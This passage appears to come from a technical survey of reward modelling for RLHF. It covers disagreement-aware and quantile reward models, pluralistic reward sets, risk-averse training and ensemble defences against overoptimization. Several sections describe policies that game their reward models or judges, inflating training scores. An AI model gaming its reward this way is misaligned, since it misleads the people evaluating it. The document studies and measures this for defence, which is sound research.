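The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct into reward models, using either the aggregated labels or every annotator's vote, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes gave its favored response an average win probability of 79% when no annotator opposed the majority, and 66% when most annotators had called the pair a tie. Training on every vote lowered these figures to 67% and 58%, but the model still treated pairs that annotators disagreed on much like pairs they agreed on. A regression model trained on HelpSteer2's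 aggregated ratings had the same problem. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed, 0.86 when they called a tie, and 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses.

The paper's own reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, as in distributional preference learning, but it learns from more of what annotators reported. It treats the difference between two scores as normal, with mean μ(a) − μ(b) and variance

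s(a)² + s(b)² − 2ρ · s(a) · s(b)

where the correlation ρ rises with the share of annotators who called a tie. A difference of less than half a point either way counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. Training matches the predicted probabilities of these outcomes to the actual votes.

Suppose two responses have equal means and no correlation. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the model predicts 76% ties and almost no significant preferences. If both are 2, it predicts 14% ties, with 30% of annotators significantly preferring each response. To flag likely disagreement, the researchers take a weighted sum of the two standard deviations and subtract the gap between the means.

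A model trained on HelpSteer2 predicts what share of annotators would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. Its disagreement score is the predicted share of 1s times the predicted share of 5s, which peaks at 0.25 when half the annotators are predicted to give a 1 and the other half a 5.

The researchers measured accuracy and the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Accuracy is how often a model gave the higher score to the response that an annotator chose. AUROC is the chance that a pair of responses that strongly split annotators gets a higher disagreement score than one that did not strongly split them, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a Bradley-Terry model, a smaller gap between the two responses' scores counts as more predicted disagreement.

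| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority votes | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, original loss of Siththaranjan and colleagues | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
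| Predicted ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Two much larger public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, also predicted disagreement poorly, with AUROCs of 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref.

The new loss detects splits without losing accuracy, but only weakly. If strongly split pairs were as common in the test set as in MultiPref as a whole, the test set had only about 55 of them, which gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.04. In that case, the improvement over Bradley-Terry is probably real, but the improvement over the original mean-and-variance loss could be chance. The original loss also ignores ties and the strength of preferences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correlation term.

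Language models acting as judges have similar trouble. On MultiPref, one judge named a winner in 73.8% of pairs where annotators diverged and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five annotators label each conversation turn, and all five agreed about a quarter of the time. A judge giving binary verdicts matched the annotators' most common label 93% of the time when all five agreed, 80% when three or four did, and 75.5% when only two did. Some of this decline is unavoidable, since a label chosen by only two of five annotators is an unreliable target. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) also found that ratings by language models, reward models and judges follow human ratings less closely where annotators disagree.

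A predictor with an AUROC of 0.65 is a poor basis for marking down individual responses, but it can help people decide what to inspect. *Diverging Preferences* ran its rating model on five leading language models' responses to WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests scored by a language model judge, and then examined the 50 prompts with the highest average disagreement scores. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and in 8 the request was ambiguous. The benchmark's judge preferred the complying response in all 21, so a developer who had chosen a cautious policy would have lost points for it.

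### What comparisons leave undetermined

The cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.5 also fix the units of the scores. Doubling every mean and standard deviation would turn many predicted ties into predicted preferences, and the votes would contradict them. Most preference data record only which response won, and there the units are arbitrary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that a Gaussian reward model, its name for the mean-and-variance type, makes the same predictions if cμ + b replaces every μ and cs replaces every s, for any b and any positive c:

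(cμ(a) + b − cμ(b) − b) / √(c²s(a)² + c²s(b)²) = (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)

Such a change of units preserves rankings by quantile but can change rankings by mean minus λ times variance. Multiplying the scores by c has the same effect on the latter rankings as multiplying λ by c. Suppose response A has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and response B has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.5. With λ = 0.5, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.475, so A wins. Doubling all four numbers gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.7, so B wins. Both versions fit the comparisons equally well, so the comparisons cannot be used to determine which response is better under this rule.

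The scale of the rewards matters in policy training even when training uses only the mean, because doubling the rewards has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. The values of b and c could also differ between prompts without changing any prediction, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. A standard deviation of 2 on a question about abortion and 1 on a question about pasta therefore would not show that abortion is more divisive. Predicted ratings on a fixed scale of 1 to 5, such as those in the WildBench search, avoid this problem.

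The paper's remedy is to add judgments of single responses. Suppose annotators also report whether a response clears a low quality threshold τ₁ and a higher one τ₂. If its utility is normal, the shares who answer yes are

q₁ = Φ((μ − τ₁)/s) and q₂ = Φ((μ − τ₂)/s)

Write z₁ and z₂ for the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then μ − τ₁ = s·z₁ and μ − τ₂ = s·z₂. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the standard deviation, and the mean follows:

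s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of annotators say that a response clears the lower threshold and 50% say that it clears the higher one, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If 98% say that it clears the lower threshold and 50% still say that it clears the higher one, then z₁ is about 2, so the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is only about 1.

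A single threshold would not be enough, even combined with comparisons, because multiplying every score's distance from the threshold and every standard deviation by the same factor would leave all the predictions unchanged.

### How much the anchors add

Public preference datasets rarely include judgments of this kind, so the researchers collected them from three AI models. One was a Skywork reward model with 3 billion parameters. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, graded each response on six criteria. The researchers then labeled each response low, middle or high, using the 25th and 75th percentiles of each model's scores as thresholds, and called these labels anchors. The training loss was the usual comparison loss plus 0.1 times a loss on the anchors.

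This departs from the theory, whose derivation uses the share of people who think a response clears a threshold. Here, a single AI grader gives each response one fixed label. If the network could predict those labels perfectly, the anchor loss would push its standard deviations toward zero, however much people disagreed. The loss would widen them only where the network can't predict the grader's label, which is closer to model uncertainty than to disagreement. The votes still push the standard deviations toward human disagreement, so they end up reflecting a mixture of the two. In a simulation, the model recovered both means and standard deviations well, but the researchers drew the anchors from the true distribution of utilities, so this confirms the mathematics without testing the use of AI graders.

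The experiments used MultiPref, HelpSteer2, its successor HelpSteer3, and PersonalLLM, in which ten reward models serve as the annotators. The researchers trained reward models on the share of votes for each response, but they discarded pairs with an even split, where disagreement is greatest. They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a public collection of pairs in which one response is clearly better. The table gives the accuracy of models built on Llama networks of three sizes.

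| Training data and size | Bradley-Terry, vote shares | Bradley-Terry, majority votes | Gaussian | Gaussian with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| MultiPref, 3B | 71.7% | 75.9% | 73.2% | 78.4–82.1% |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 69.0% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 79.9–83.8% |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |

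The anchored models usually did best, but their margins varied widely. With the 3B network on MultiPref, they scored 5 to 9 points higher than the plain Gaussian model and beat Bradley-Terry trained on majority votes by somewhat less. With the 8B network on HelpSteer2, they had almost no advantage. With the 1B network on MultiPref, two of the three baselines scored below 50%, worse than guessing, so they are a weak standard of comparison.

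Anchors had mixed effects on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. After training on MultiPref, the 3B Bradley-Terry model reached 59.3% accuracy, while the model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors reached 58.2%. When the models were trained on HelpSteer3, anchors raised accuracy from 60.9% to between 61.4% and 63.0%.

Removing the ambiguity in the scores cannot by itself explain the gains on RewardBench. Accuracy depends only on which response to a prompt has the higher mean, and a common shift or rescaling never changes that. The most likely explanation is the graders' knowledge. On RewardBench, the Skywork model scored 93.1% by itself, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 86.1% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 81.7%, and none of the baselines received the graders' labels. The PPE-P results also fit this explanation. The two DeepSeek graders scored only 59.3% and 57.6% there, about the same as the models they were teaching,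 while Skywork scored 66.5% and produced the largest gain on HelpSteer3.

However, the anchored models did more than copy their graders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was a worse grader than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on RewardBench, but it produced better 3B reward models from both MultiPref and HelpSteer3. The 3B model trained on HelpSteer3 with Flash's labels also outscored Flash itself, 83.8% to 81.7%. Combining human votes with a grader's labels could produce this result without modeling variance. Testing this would require training a single-score reward model on the same votes and anchors. Until someone does, most of the gain in accuracy is better credited to the extra labels than to modeling disagreement.

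The researchers also used the 3B reward models trained on MultiPref to guide a 1B policy, with the 13B UltraRM as the gold reward model. In best-of-n selection with up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, the anchored models selected responses with higher gold scores than the baselines did. Ranking by lower quantiles raised the average gold score further. This is evidence that the learned spread helps identify overrated responses. But UltraRM gives only one score per response, which doesn't measure disagreement, so the result doesn't show that the selected responses were less divisive.

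In PPO training, gold scores stayed high for policies trained on the anchored models but fell quickly for those trained on the plain Gaussian model or on Bradley-Terry fitted to majority votes. The researchers do not report such a collapse for Bradley-Terry fitted to vote shares, even though that model has no spread. A spread was therefore not enough to prevent overoptimization, and may not have been necessary. The quantile comparison covered only best-of-n, so the PPO results provide little evidence about risk-averse training.

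### Who should be able to block a response

Suppose a developer could predict disagreement perfectly. Would it be right to mark responses down for it? One worry is that the penalty would favor bland answers and hand small groups a veto. Imagine a response worth +1 to the people who like it and −1 to those who don't, competing with a dull one worth 0 to everybody. The share of opponents needed for the dull response to win depends heavily on the measure:

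| Measure | Share of opponents at which the dull response wins |
|---|---|
| Mean | 50% |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 29% |
| 10% quantile | 10% |
| CVaR at 10% | 5% |

The causes of disagreement make this worry more serious. Verbosity was a factor in about 40% of the diverging pairs, and the choice between complying and refusing in about 5%. A uniform penalty on disagreement would therefore fall mostly on matters of style. For example, one MultiPref user asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", and annotators disagreed about which response was better. A policy that avoided disagreement would learn to write nonsense verse that no one objects to, which is probably not what the user wanted.

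Defenders of the penalty can answer that averaging overrides people with a lot at stake. For example, suppose dieting advice is worth +1 to 95% of readers and −10 to the 5% who have an eating disorder. Its average is 0.95 − 0.5 = +0.45, so a policy that maximizes the average would give it. Every risk-averse measure in the table except the 10% quantile rejects it, and the quantile misses the harm only because the harmed group is less than 10% of readers.

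This answer works when the minority stands to lose but fails when it stands to gain, because variance measures how far apart people are regardless of who is harmed. The Pell Grant information, for example, is worth 10 points to a fifth of students and −1 to the rest. Its average is +1.2, but its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 11² = 19.4, so a λ above 0.06 is enough to reject the response that the poorer students need.

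The case for a penalty is thus strong for serious harms and weak for matters of taste. Some developers already deliberately grant a veto in one area, by having the model refuse whenever any user would think it should. A developer could use predicted disagreement just as selectively. The model might ask a clarifying question when annotators disagree because a request is ambiguous, and be cautious when they disagree about safety. If they disagree about length, the developer might let users set it. This requires predicting the cause of a disagreement as well as its size, and a standard deviation measures only the size.

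None of these experiments measured blandness directly. The higher gold scores from lower quantiles are evidence that caution need not reduce average quality, but a single gold model reflects only one set of preferences, so its scores could not show whether the policy had stopped serving people with different ones.

### Keeping several reward functions

A developer can also keep the disagreement instead of penalizing it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a small set of weighted reward models and a separate policy for each. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that favor a response equals the share of annotators who favor it. If 70% of annotators prefer a blunt critique to a gentle one, reward models with a combined weight of 0.7 should rank the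 blunt one higher.

The developer can then show users the answers from all the policies, merge those answers into one, pick the policy that suits a given user, or choose a policy at random according to the weights. With random choice, a view that a tenth of annotators hold would shape about a tenth of the responses, without blocking the others or being lost in an average.

The set can be small. If a developer could copy k annotators at random, the expected squared error in the share for a pair would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true share. This never exceeds 1/(4k), so with 25 copies it would be at most 0.01. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is much harder. Halpern and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard even for a single prompt with exactly known vote shares, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP.

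Their practical method builds the set one model at a time. The researchers train the first reward model to match the vote shares, calculate its error on each pair, and train the next model on those errors. After each addition, they readjust all the weights. Pairs that the existing set predicts badly therefore have the most influence on the next model.

They built sets of eight models from Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a dataset of Reddit post summaries. On new prompts, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single reward model, and the gains leveled off at around six. This comparison is less demanding than it sounds because it treats the single model as predicting 100% of the vote for one response, which gives a squared error of at least 0.3² = 0.09 on a 70–30 split. A Bradley-Terry model that predicted a 70% win probability would have no error on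 that pair. The comparison makes more sense for the policies than for the predictions, because a policy trained on one reward model learns to favor that model's top responses even when the predicted margin is small.

A set of reward models that reflects annotators' views could also reflect extreme ones. Halpern and colleagues prove that removing outliers, the models that disagree with the population far more than the best available one does, reduces calibration by only a limited amount. But this result is least useful where opinion is most divided. In MultiPref the majority's share averages 63%, so even the best reward model disagrees with about 37% of votes, and no model could disagree three times as often because that would exceed 100%. The theorem therefore justifies removing hardly any models on such data, and a developer would need separate rules against harmful responses.

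The researchers accept that matching the population is sometimes the wrong goal. They think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested or sensitive subjects. But they warn that refusing too readily makes a system less useful, and that answers that seem neutral can hide biased framing.

They had each reward model rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts instead of training policies on the models, and found that the rankings within a set differed considerably. Some of this difference may be error, because later models in the set learn from the earlier ones' errors, including chance variation in three or four votes. The experiment also does not show whether each policy would overoptimize its own reward model. Keeping several reward functions prevents one group's preferences from erasing another's, but each function is still an imperfect proxy that a policy can exploit.

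## A quantile reward model used for risk-averse training

In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Nicolai Dorka trained a policy on a risk-averse score, which none of the language model experiments described so far did. The reward model, called the Quantile Reward Model (QRM), predicts each quantile of a response's score separately, so the scores need not follow a normal distribution.

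### Fitting a quantile

Ordinary regression penalizes the squared error of a prediction, and the prediction with the lowest penalty is the mean. Quantile regression replaces the squared error with the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss. For a quantile level α, an actual score y and a prediction p, the loss is

α · (y − p) if y is above p, and (1 − α) · (p − y) if y is below p

At α = 0.1, guessing too high costs nine times as much as guessing too low by the same amount. Suppose that five similar responses have scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the model has to make one prediction for all of them. The total loss is:

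| Prediction | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.26** | 1.30 | 2.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | **0.50** | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 1.26 | 0.70 | **0.14** |

The best prediction is the lowest score at α = 0.1, the median at α = 0.5 and the highest score at α = 0.9. To see why, raise the prediction slightly. The loss grows at a rate of 1 − α for each score below the prediction and shrinks at a rate of α for each score above it. If a share F of the scores lies below, the net change is

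F · (1 − α) − (1 − F) · α = F − α

so the loss stops falling when F reaches α, which is the definition of the quantile. A model that predicts several quantiles needs a separate output for each, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, explains. Together the outputs can describe a lopsided distribution or one with two peaks.

### Nineteen attributes and a gate

Dorka started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 network that other researchers had trained as a Bradley-Terry reward model. Dorka froze this backbone and ran each training response through it only once, so the rest of the training took little compute.

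The first training step used eight public datasets that together score responses on 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and the readability of code. Dorka rescaled the scores for each attribute to run from 0 to 1 and used at most 60,000 examples per attribute. For each attribute, he fitted 19 linear functions of the backbone's output, one for each quantile from 5% to 95% in steps of five percentage points, which gives 361 predictions per response.

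In the second step, a small gating network learned from preference pairs how much each attribute matters for a given prompt. The weights it assigns to the attributes are never negative and add up to 1. For example, it could put most of the weight on readability for a programming question and on safety for a question about poisons.

Because the labels are scores on a fixed scale, the quantiles avoid the arbitrary units of models trained only on comparisons. The meaning of their spread is less clear. The regressions learn it from score differences between responses with similar backbone representations. Some of these differences arise because raters disagree, and others because the frozen backbone's representations omit something that affects the score. Many of the raters are also AI judges, whose inconsistencies may not resemble human disagreement. Dorka suggests training on raw, conflicting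 annotations as future work.

Nothing in the model makes the spread widen on unfamiliar responses either. Each quantile is a fixed linear function, so for a response unlike anything in the training data, the 5% and 95% quantiles could be far apart or close together. The spread is therefore a poor measure of model uncertainty, the kind of uncertainty that matters most for overoptimization.

The predicted quantiles can cross, so that the 5% quantile is above the 10% one, because separate regressions don't constrain one another. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) criticize QRM for this and for unstable estimates in the tails, which a risk-averse policy relies on most. QRM's lowest quantile is 5%, so a serious complaint from 3% of raters could leave every quantile it estimates unchanged.

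### How averaging hides a conflict

QRM has to merge 19 distributions into one. Dorka describes the result as a mixture, but the method averages the quantile values. With wᵢ for the weight of attribute i, the two procedures are

averaging quantiles: Q(α) = Σᵢ wᵢ · Qᵢ(α)

mixing distributions: F(r) = Σᵢ wᵢ · Fᵢ(r)

where Qᵢ(α) is the attribute's quantile at level α, and Fᵢ(r) is the probability that its score is at most r. Suppose that a response is certain to score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and that the two attributes have equal weights. Every quantile of the average is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, so the combined score appears certain. A true mixture has half its probability at 0.1 and half at 0.9, and its 5% quantile is 0.1.

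Forecasters have long known about this difference. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, compare the two procedures for combining predictions of epidemics. Both give the same mean, but the variance of a mixture is

average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

and averaging quantiles largely discards the second term. In their example, one forecast is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and the other has mean 120 and standard deviation 5. Averaging quantiles gives a single peak at 110 with a standard deviation of 7.5. The mixture has two peaks and a standard deviation of about 12.7.

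The narrower distribution from averaging quantiles can be an advantage. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* argues that this method can produce better economic forecasts, and Howerton and colleagues recommend it when the forecasts are noisy estimates of the same quantity, because the high and low ones should then cancel out. But safety and helpfulness are different quantities, so letting a high helpfulness score cancel a low safety score removes the warning that a response may be unsafe.

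Dorka's procedure is defensible if the reward is defined as a weighted sum of the attributes. Two equally weighted attributes whose scores are certain to be 0.9 and 0.1 then give a reward that is certain to be 0.5. Averaging quantiles gives the exact distribution of the sum when the attributes rise and fall together, but exaggerates the spread when they vary independently. For example, if two equally weighted, independent attributes are normally distributed with standard deviations of 0.2, their weighted sum has a standard deviation of 0.14, while averaging their quantiles gives 0.2. The training data can't show which assumption is right for safety and helpfulness, because the dataset with the safety labels has no helpfulness scores.

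Even on this reading, the spread measures uncertainty about the total and cannot be used to detect a conflict between attributes. A mixture is the better description when each annotator applies a single criterion, as in the HH-RLHF comparisons that Siththaranjan and colleagues used. QRM's distribution can still have two peaks if the scores for one attribute do, but opposing scores on different attributes offset each other.

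For risk-averse training, this can reverse the choice between two responses, such as the helpful but unsafe response and a duller one that is certain to score 0.4 on both attributes. Averaging gives the unsafe response a certain 0.5 and the dull one a certain 0.4, so the unsafe response wins under every risk measure. With a mixture, the dull response wins on the 5% quantile by 0.4 to 0.1. It also wins under exponential utility with a risk tolerance of 0.2, where the unsafe response's mixture is worth the same as a certain score of about 0.23.

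A developer could correct this without retraining by pooling the 361 predicted values and weighting each by the gate's weight for its attribute. The mean would stay the same, and so would any benchmark result that depends only on it. However, the attributes include verbosity and complexity, so a short, simple answer to a simple question would seem risky because it scores low on both. The developer would have to decide which attributes should carry a heavy penalty for low scores, and the gate's weights don't provide that information because they come from ordinary preference pairs.

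### Benchmark scores

On RewardBench, QRM scored 91.2. ArmoRM, which uses the same backbone and attributes but predicts a single value for each attribute, scored 90.8, and the Bradley-Terry backbone scored 83.6. QRM scored slightly lower than ArmoRM on safety.

ArmoRM, which does not use quantiles, had already gained 7.2 of the 7.6 points over the backbone. The remaining 0.4 is too small to interpret, because RewardBench's 2,985 test pairs give each score a sampling error of about half a point. The benchmark also tests only the mean of QRM's distribution, so it does not show whether the spread is right.

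These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested a later QRM with 27 billion parameters on seven benchmarks, alongside the single-score Skywork model that serves as its backbone:

| Benchmark | Single-score backbone | 27B QRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 94.3 | 94.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 75.3 | 76.7 |
| PPE, human preferences | 63.6 | 52.3 |
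| PPE, correctness | 61.9 | 54.8 |
| RMB | 69.4 | 53.4 |
| RM-Bench | 67.6 | 65.9 |
| JudgeBench | 66.5 | 57.5 |
| Average | 71.2 | 65.0 |

QRM was competitive on the two versions of RewardBench but scored lower than the other models on every other benchmark. On PPE's human preferences, it was barely better than guessing. The use of quantiles may not be the cause. This version replaced the 19 attributes with five from HelpSteer2, including verbosity and complexity, and a weighted average of those five may be too crude a measure of quality. An 8-billion-parameter QRM did much better, averaging 69.5, compared with 69.1 and 70.1 for two Skywork single-score models of the same size.

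In the same tests, ArmoRM's lead of almost six points over the original backbone on RewardBench also disappeared in the seven-benchmark average, where ArmoRM scored 67.4 and the backbone 67.5. Better data made far more difference than a new output layer. Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 8 billion parameters on 26 million carefully selected pairs, and it averaged 85.8.

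Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, also predict quantiles, but use the median as the reward and give less influence to responses with a wide predicted range. Wang and colleagues replace the fixed grid of quantiles with samples. Their model produces a set of attribute scores by gradually removing noise from random numbers, and repeating this many times builds up a distribution. With the same data and frozen backbone, it matched or beat the output layers of both ArmoRM and QRM on five benchmarks.

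A good benchmark score does not guarantee a good policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that its benchmark predicted best-of-n results well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models, but predicted PPO results less reliably. Nine reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 all produced policies that averaged about 60 on a set of other tasks. Three with scores of 69 to 73 produced policies that averaged only 54 to 56, apparently because these reward models came from a different base model than the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between original RewardBench scores and training results among the top models. A training experiment is therefore needed to determine whether QRM helps in training.

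### Training a policy on the lower tail

Dorka fine-tuned a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, then trained two copies with QRM as the reward model. One copy maximized the mean of the predicted distribution. The other maximized exponential utility, which Dorka computed by applying the utility function to each predicted quantile and averaging the results.

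The training algorithm was REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a simpler alternative to PPO. For each prompt, the policy generates several responses (two in this case), and RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. It then makes the higher-reward response more likely and the lower-reward one less likely, in proportion to the difference.

Suppose that all of response A's quantiles are 0.5, while half of response B's are 0.2 and half are 0.9. B has the higher mean, 0.55, so the first policy learns to favor B. With a risk tolerance of 0.2, A has the higher expected exponential utility (−0.08, compared with −0.19 for B), so the second policy learns to favor A.

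By the end of training, QRM's estimates of the 5% to 25% quantiles were higher for the risk-averse policy than for the risk-neutral one, while the mean reward was similar. Dorka concludes that risk-averse training produces fewer very poor or inappropriate responses without lowering overall performance.

The experiment shows that RLOO can optimize a risk-averse score without greatly lowering the mean reward, as measured by QRM. The evidence does not fully support the conclusion about poor responses, because QRM both supplied the training reward and scored the results. Exponential utility rewards a policy for raising QRM's lower quantiles, so their rise mainly confirms that the optimization worked. They would also rise if the policy had found responses whose lower quantiles QRM overestimates, which is overoptimization of the tail. Similarly, if averaging hid a conflict between helpfulness and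 safety, neither the reward nor the evaluation would reflect it.

The lower quantiles also describe the range of scores that one response might receive, not how often a policy writes bad responses. A training curve averages the 5% quantile over many responses. The average is 0.4 if every response has a 5% quantile of 0.4, but also if the quantile is 0.42 for 95% of responses and 0.02 for the other 5%. The curve would not distinguish the first policy from the second, which writes a terrible response one time in twenty.

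The comparison has two further problems. Dorka trained one policy of each kind, so part of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs. Exponential utility also changes the scale of the reward. With a risk tolerance of 0.2, a small increase from a score of 0.5 raises the utility by only about 0.4 times as much, so the same β would restrain the risk-averse policy about 2.4 times as strongly. Some of that policy's caution might then come from staying closer to the starting model. Comparing policies at the same KL divergence from that model would separate this effect from the effect of risk aversion.

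### Why the judge has to be independent

Later experiments show that a policy's score from its own reward model can be a poor measure of its quality. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained policies with language models as judges, some of which reasoned before giving a score. Policies trained with either kind of judge eventually earned almost the highest possible reward from that judge, so the training scores alone could not distinguish the two groups. A separate, stronger judge found that the policies trained with reasoning judges had kept improving, while the others had learned to exploit their judges' weaknesses.

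*SeekJudge* (2026) measures the problem in AI agents that operate a computer. During training, both the reward model and a rule-based check judged every attempt at a task. With one reward model, its pass rate rose 25.0 percentage points more than the rule-based pass rate. With two others, the differences were 4.2 and 2.9 points. An outside check is therefore needed to tell how much a training reward is inflated.

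A second judge can substitute for rules where none exist. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded the policy every 20 training steps on unfamiliar prompts, using both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family, and checked whether the gap between their scores grew. A constant bias, such as a judge always scoring half a point too high, doesn't affect that growth. As with any gold model, this method would miss a flaw that both judges share.

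A direct test of Dorka's claim would have people rate responses from both policies and count the very bad ones. Such responses may be rare, so the test would need a large sample. If risk-averse training cut their frequency from 2% to 1%, detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 2,300 rated responses from each policy. A separate safety classifier could screen far more responses, and people could then check the ones it flags and a random sample of the rest.

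## Five reward models tested against a simulated true reward

Coste and colleagues optimized language model policies against ensembles of reward models and scored the results with a gold reward model that was not used in the optimization. This gave them an independent evaluation, which Dorka's experiments lacked. The spread they use is the disagreement between an ensemble's members, which estimates model uncertainty.

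### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose that an ensemble has k members, which give a response the scores r₁ to r_k. The three rules are

mean: m = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum: the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

variance-penalized: m − λ · v, where v is the average of (rᵢ − m)²

The example below applies them to three answers and an ensemble of five reward models. Answer A is plain and correct. Answer B is long and repetitive, and one member scores it too high. Answer C is excellent but unusual, and one member scores it too low.

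| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, −1 | 1.4 | −1 | 0.68 |

A developer who used only the fooled member would see B lead A by 3 points. Averaging cuts that lead to 0.2 points, which still matters when the KL penalty is weak. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would favor B over A by about 7 to 1 if the starting model gave them equal probability. The fooled member has no effect under the minimum rule, and the variance penalty puts A ahead for any λ above about 0.1.

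Answer C shows the drawback of this caution. Four of the five members score it higher than A, but both cautious rules reject it because of the fifth member's score. The minimum rule protects against overestimates as long as one member gets the score right, but it also lets a single member's low score rule out an answer.

The rules also work only if all members' scores share the same zero point, which Bradley-Terry training does not guarantee. If one member scored everything ten points lower than the others, the minimum rule would use only that member's scores. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. This removes an overall offset, but not one that varies from prompt to prompt.

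### The simulated annotator

The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. The proxy reward models came from the same family and had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and had been trained on human preferences.

Coste and colleagues had the policy write two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the better one. They trained five proxy reward models, each on all of these comparisons. The proxies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. The other layers started from the same pretrained weights in every proxy.

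The researchers ran one version of the experiment with clean labels and another in which they reversed a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They also added the noise because they found overoptimization hard to observe in best-of-n without it. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which introduced the dataset they used, had also reported that label noise caused most of the overoptimization in its simulations, and that 25% was the lowest level tested that produced any.

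Reversing a quarter of the labels leaves each one with at most 0.19 bits of information about the gold model's preference, compared with 1 bit for a clean label. By that measure, 46,000 noisy comparisons are worth about 8,700 clean ones. The noise therefore increases model uncertainty, although it was meant to represent disagreement.

### Choosing among 12,500 responses

For best-of-n, the researchers generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which with the scoring took about 700 GPU hours. They did not need new samples for every smaller n. If a proxy ranks N responses from worst to best, the response in position i is the best of a random n with probability

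C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four responses and n = 2, for example, the top one wins half the time, the second a third of the time and the third a sixth. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected result for any n. At n = 12,500 all the weight falls on the top response, so the end of each curve depends on one response per prompt.

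With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles ended with gold scores about 30% higher than the average single reward model on clean labels and about 75% higher on noisy ones. Neither cautious rule overoptimized in either case. The mean rule overoptimized on noisy labels but still finished ahead of the single models.

The 75% figure depends on the arbitrary zero point of the gold scores. Single reward models had also passed their peak by n = 12,500, so part of the gain comes from avoiding a decline that a developer could have prevented by choosing a smaller n.

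But a developer would have had trouble finding that n, or a proxy that didn't require it. Some of the five proxies overoptimized, and their loss on held-out comparisons did not predict which ones would. On clean labels, the proxy with the highest loss was among those that did not overoptimize.

### Training with PPO

In PPO training without a KL penalty, the minimum and variance rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a penalty with a weight of only 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold score. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a weight of 0.2 to stop overoptimization, and this larger penalty kept the policy so close to its starting point that it lost much of the possible improvement.

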